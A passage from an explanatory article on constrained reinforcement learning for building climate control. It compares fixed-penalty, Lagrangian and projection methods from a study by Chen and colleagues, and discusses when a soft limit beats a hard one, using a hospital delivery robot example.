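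| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Lagrangian | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3 (21.9) | 93.2 (21.3) | 61.4 (0.14) |
| 150,000 | 68.8 (11.3) | 67.1 (8.7) | 54.0 (0.12) |
| 400,000 | 49.9 (5.7) | 46.6 (2.2) | 43.7 (0.10) |
| 1.2 million | 48.7 (10.1) | 37.8 (0.6) | 40.0 (0.12) |
| 3 million | 47.1 (21.2) | 28.0 (1.6) | 57.2 (0.13) |

Each of the first three rows is an average of three runs, and each of the last two is an average of only two. Individual runs differed a lot. At 3 million steps, for example, the two Lagrangian runs had losses of 21 and 35. The differences in discomfort are much clearer than those in total loss.

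The fixed-penalty policies never learned to keep rooms comfortable, although their penalty was high enough. Chen and colleagues suspect that the shared reward caused this. If so, the Lagrangian's multiplier may have compensated by amplifying the signal from each violation. The multiplier rose from 1 to between 19 and 30 in the first 400,000 steps.

The Lagrangian policies ended with the lowest loss but did not meet their limit of 0.3 thousandths of discomfort per step. After 3 million steps, they were at 1.6 thousandths on the test buildings. Discomfort there had risen since 1.2 million steps, even though it kept falling in training. The multipliers had reached 61 and 50 and were still growing, because the policies met the limit in training only when the simulated building was almost empty.

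Projection kept rooms comfortable from the start, so early training could focus on saving energy. After about 1.3 million steps, the policies' energy use and emissions began to worsen, and by 3 million steps that part of the loss had risen by more than 40%. Both runs showed the same pattern. Chen and colleagues ruled out random exploration and the optimiser restart but did not find the cause. They suggest that the learner may credit the action it proposed, even though the building received the corrected one.

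The proof about safety filters complicates this explanation. If a learner treats the filter as part of its environment, crediting the proposed action is correct in principle. But projection can turn many proposals into the same action, so the learner can't tell which proposal was better. A penalty on the gap between the proposed and projected actions might help by drawing proposals back towards the allowed set, but the study didn't test one.

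Planning with a model did better than every learned policy. On the competition's hidden buildings, the controller with the hard limit scored 0.012, compared with 0.035 for the Lagrangian policy, 0.050 for projection and 0.059 for the fixed penalty. These are scores for single policies after 1.2 million steps. All the results come from one simulator, and the hard limit applies to predicted temperatures, so a poor model could still leave rooms uncomfortable.

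### When a penalty is the better choice

A penalty works better than a hard limit if the people who set the goal value the requirement at less than its shadow price. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the planning controllers' scores, the best soft limit beat the hard one by 1.8% at a comfort weight of 0.06 and by 28% at 0.006. For the delivery robot, the shadow price is 0.7 deliveries per unit of energy. If the hospital would accept using one more unit of energy to gain half a delivery, then saving energy is a preference, and the robot should use 12 units instead of being held to a hard limit of 10.

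Projection also requires a model that links actions to outcomes. The building's model predicts a temperature five minutes ahead, and the allowed settings form a simple shape. It is much harder to calculate which sentences will leave a reader misinformed, or which route will lead to a close pass an hour later. The designer can still penalise such outcomes after they happen, or put a multiplier on them.

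Some limits are impossible to meet at certain times. On a cold morning, no setting may bring a room into its comfort band within five minutes. A controller with a soft limit can still choose the setting that comes closest, but one with a hard limit has no permitted setting to choose. Chen and colleagues gave their hard-limit controller a fallback rule for such cases, which was to minimise discomfort first and cost second. The delivery robot also needs a fallback rule. If a broken lift leaves it in a corridor with its 10 units used up, it could draw on the reserve to reach the nearest place where it blocks nobody, and log the excess.
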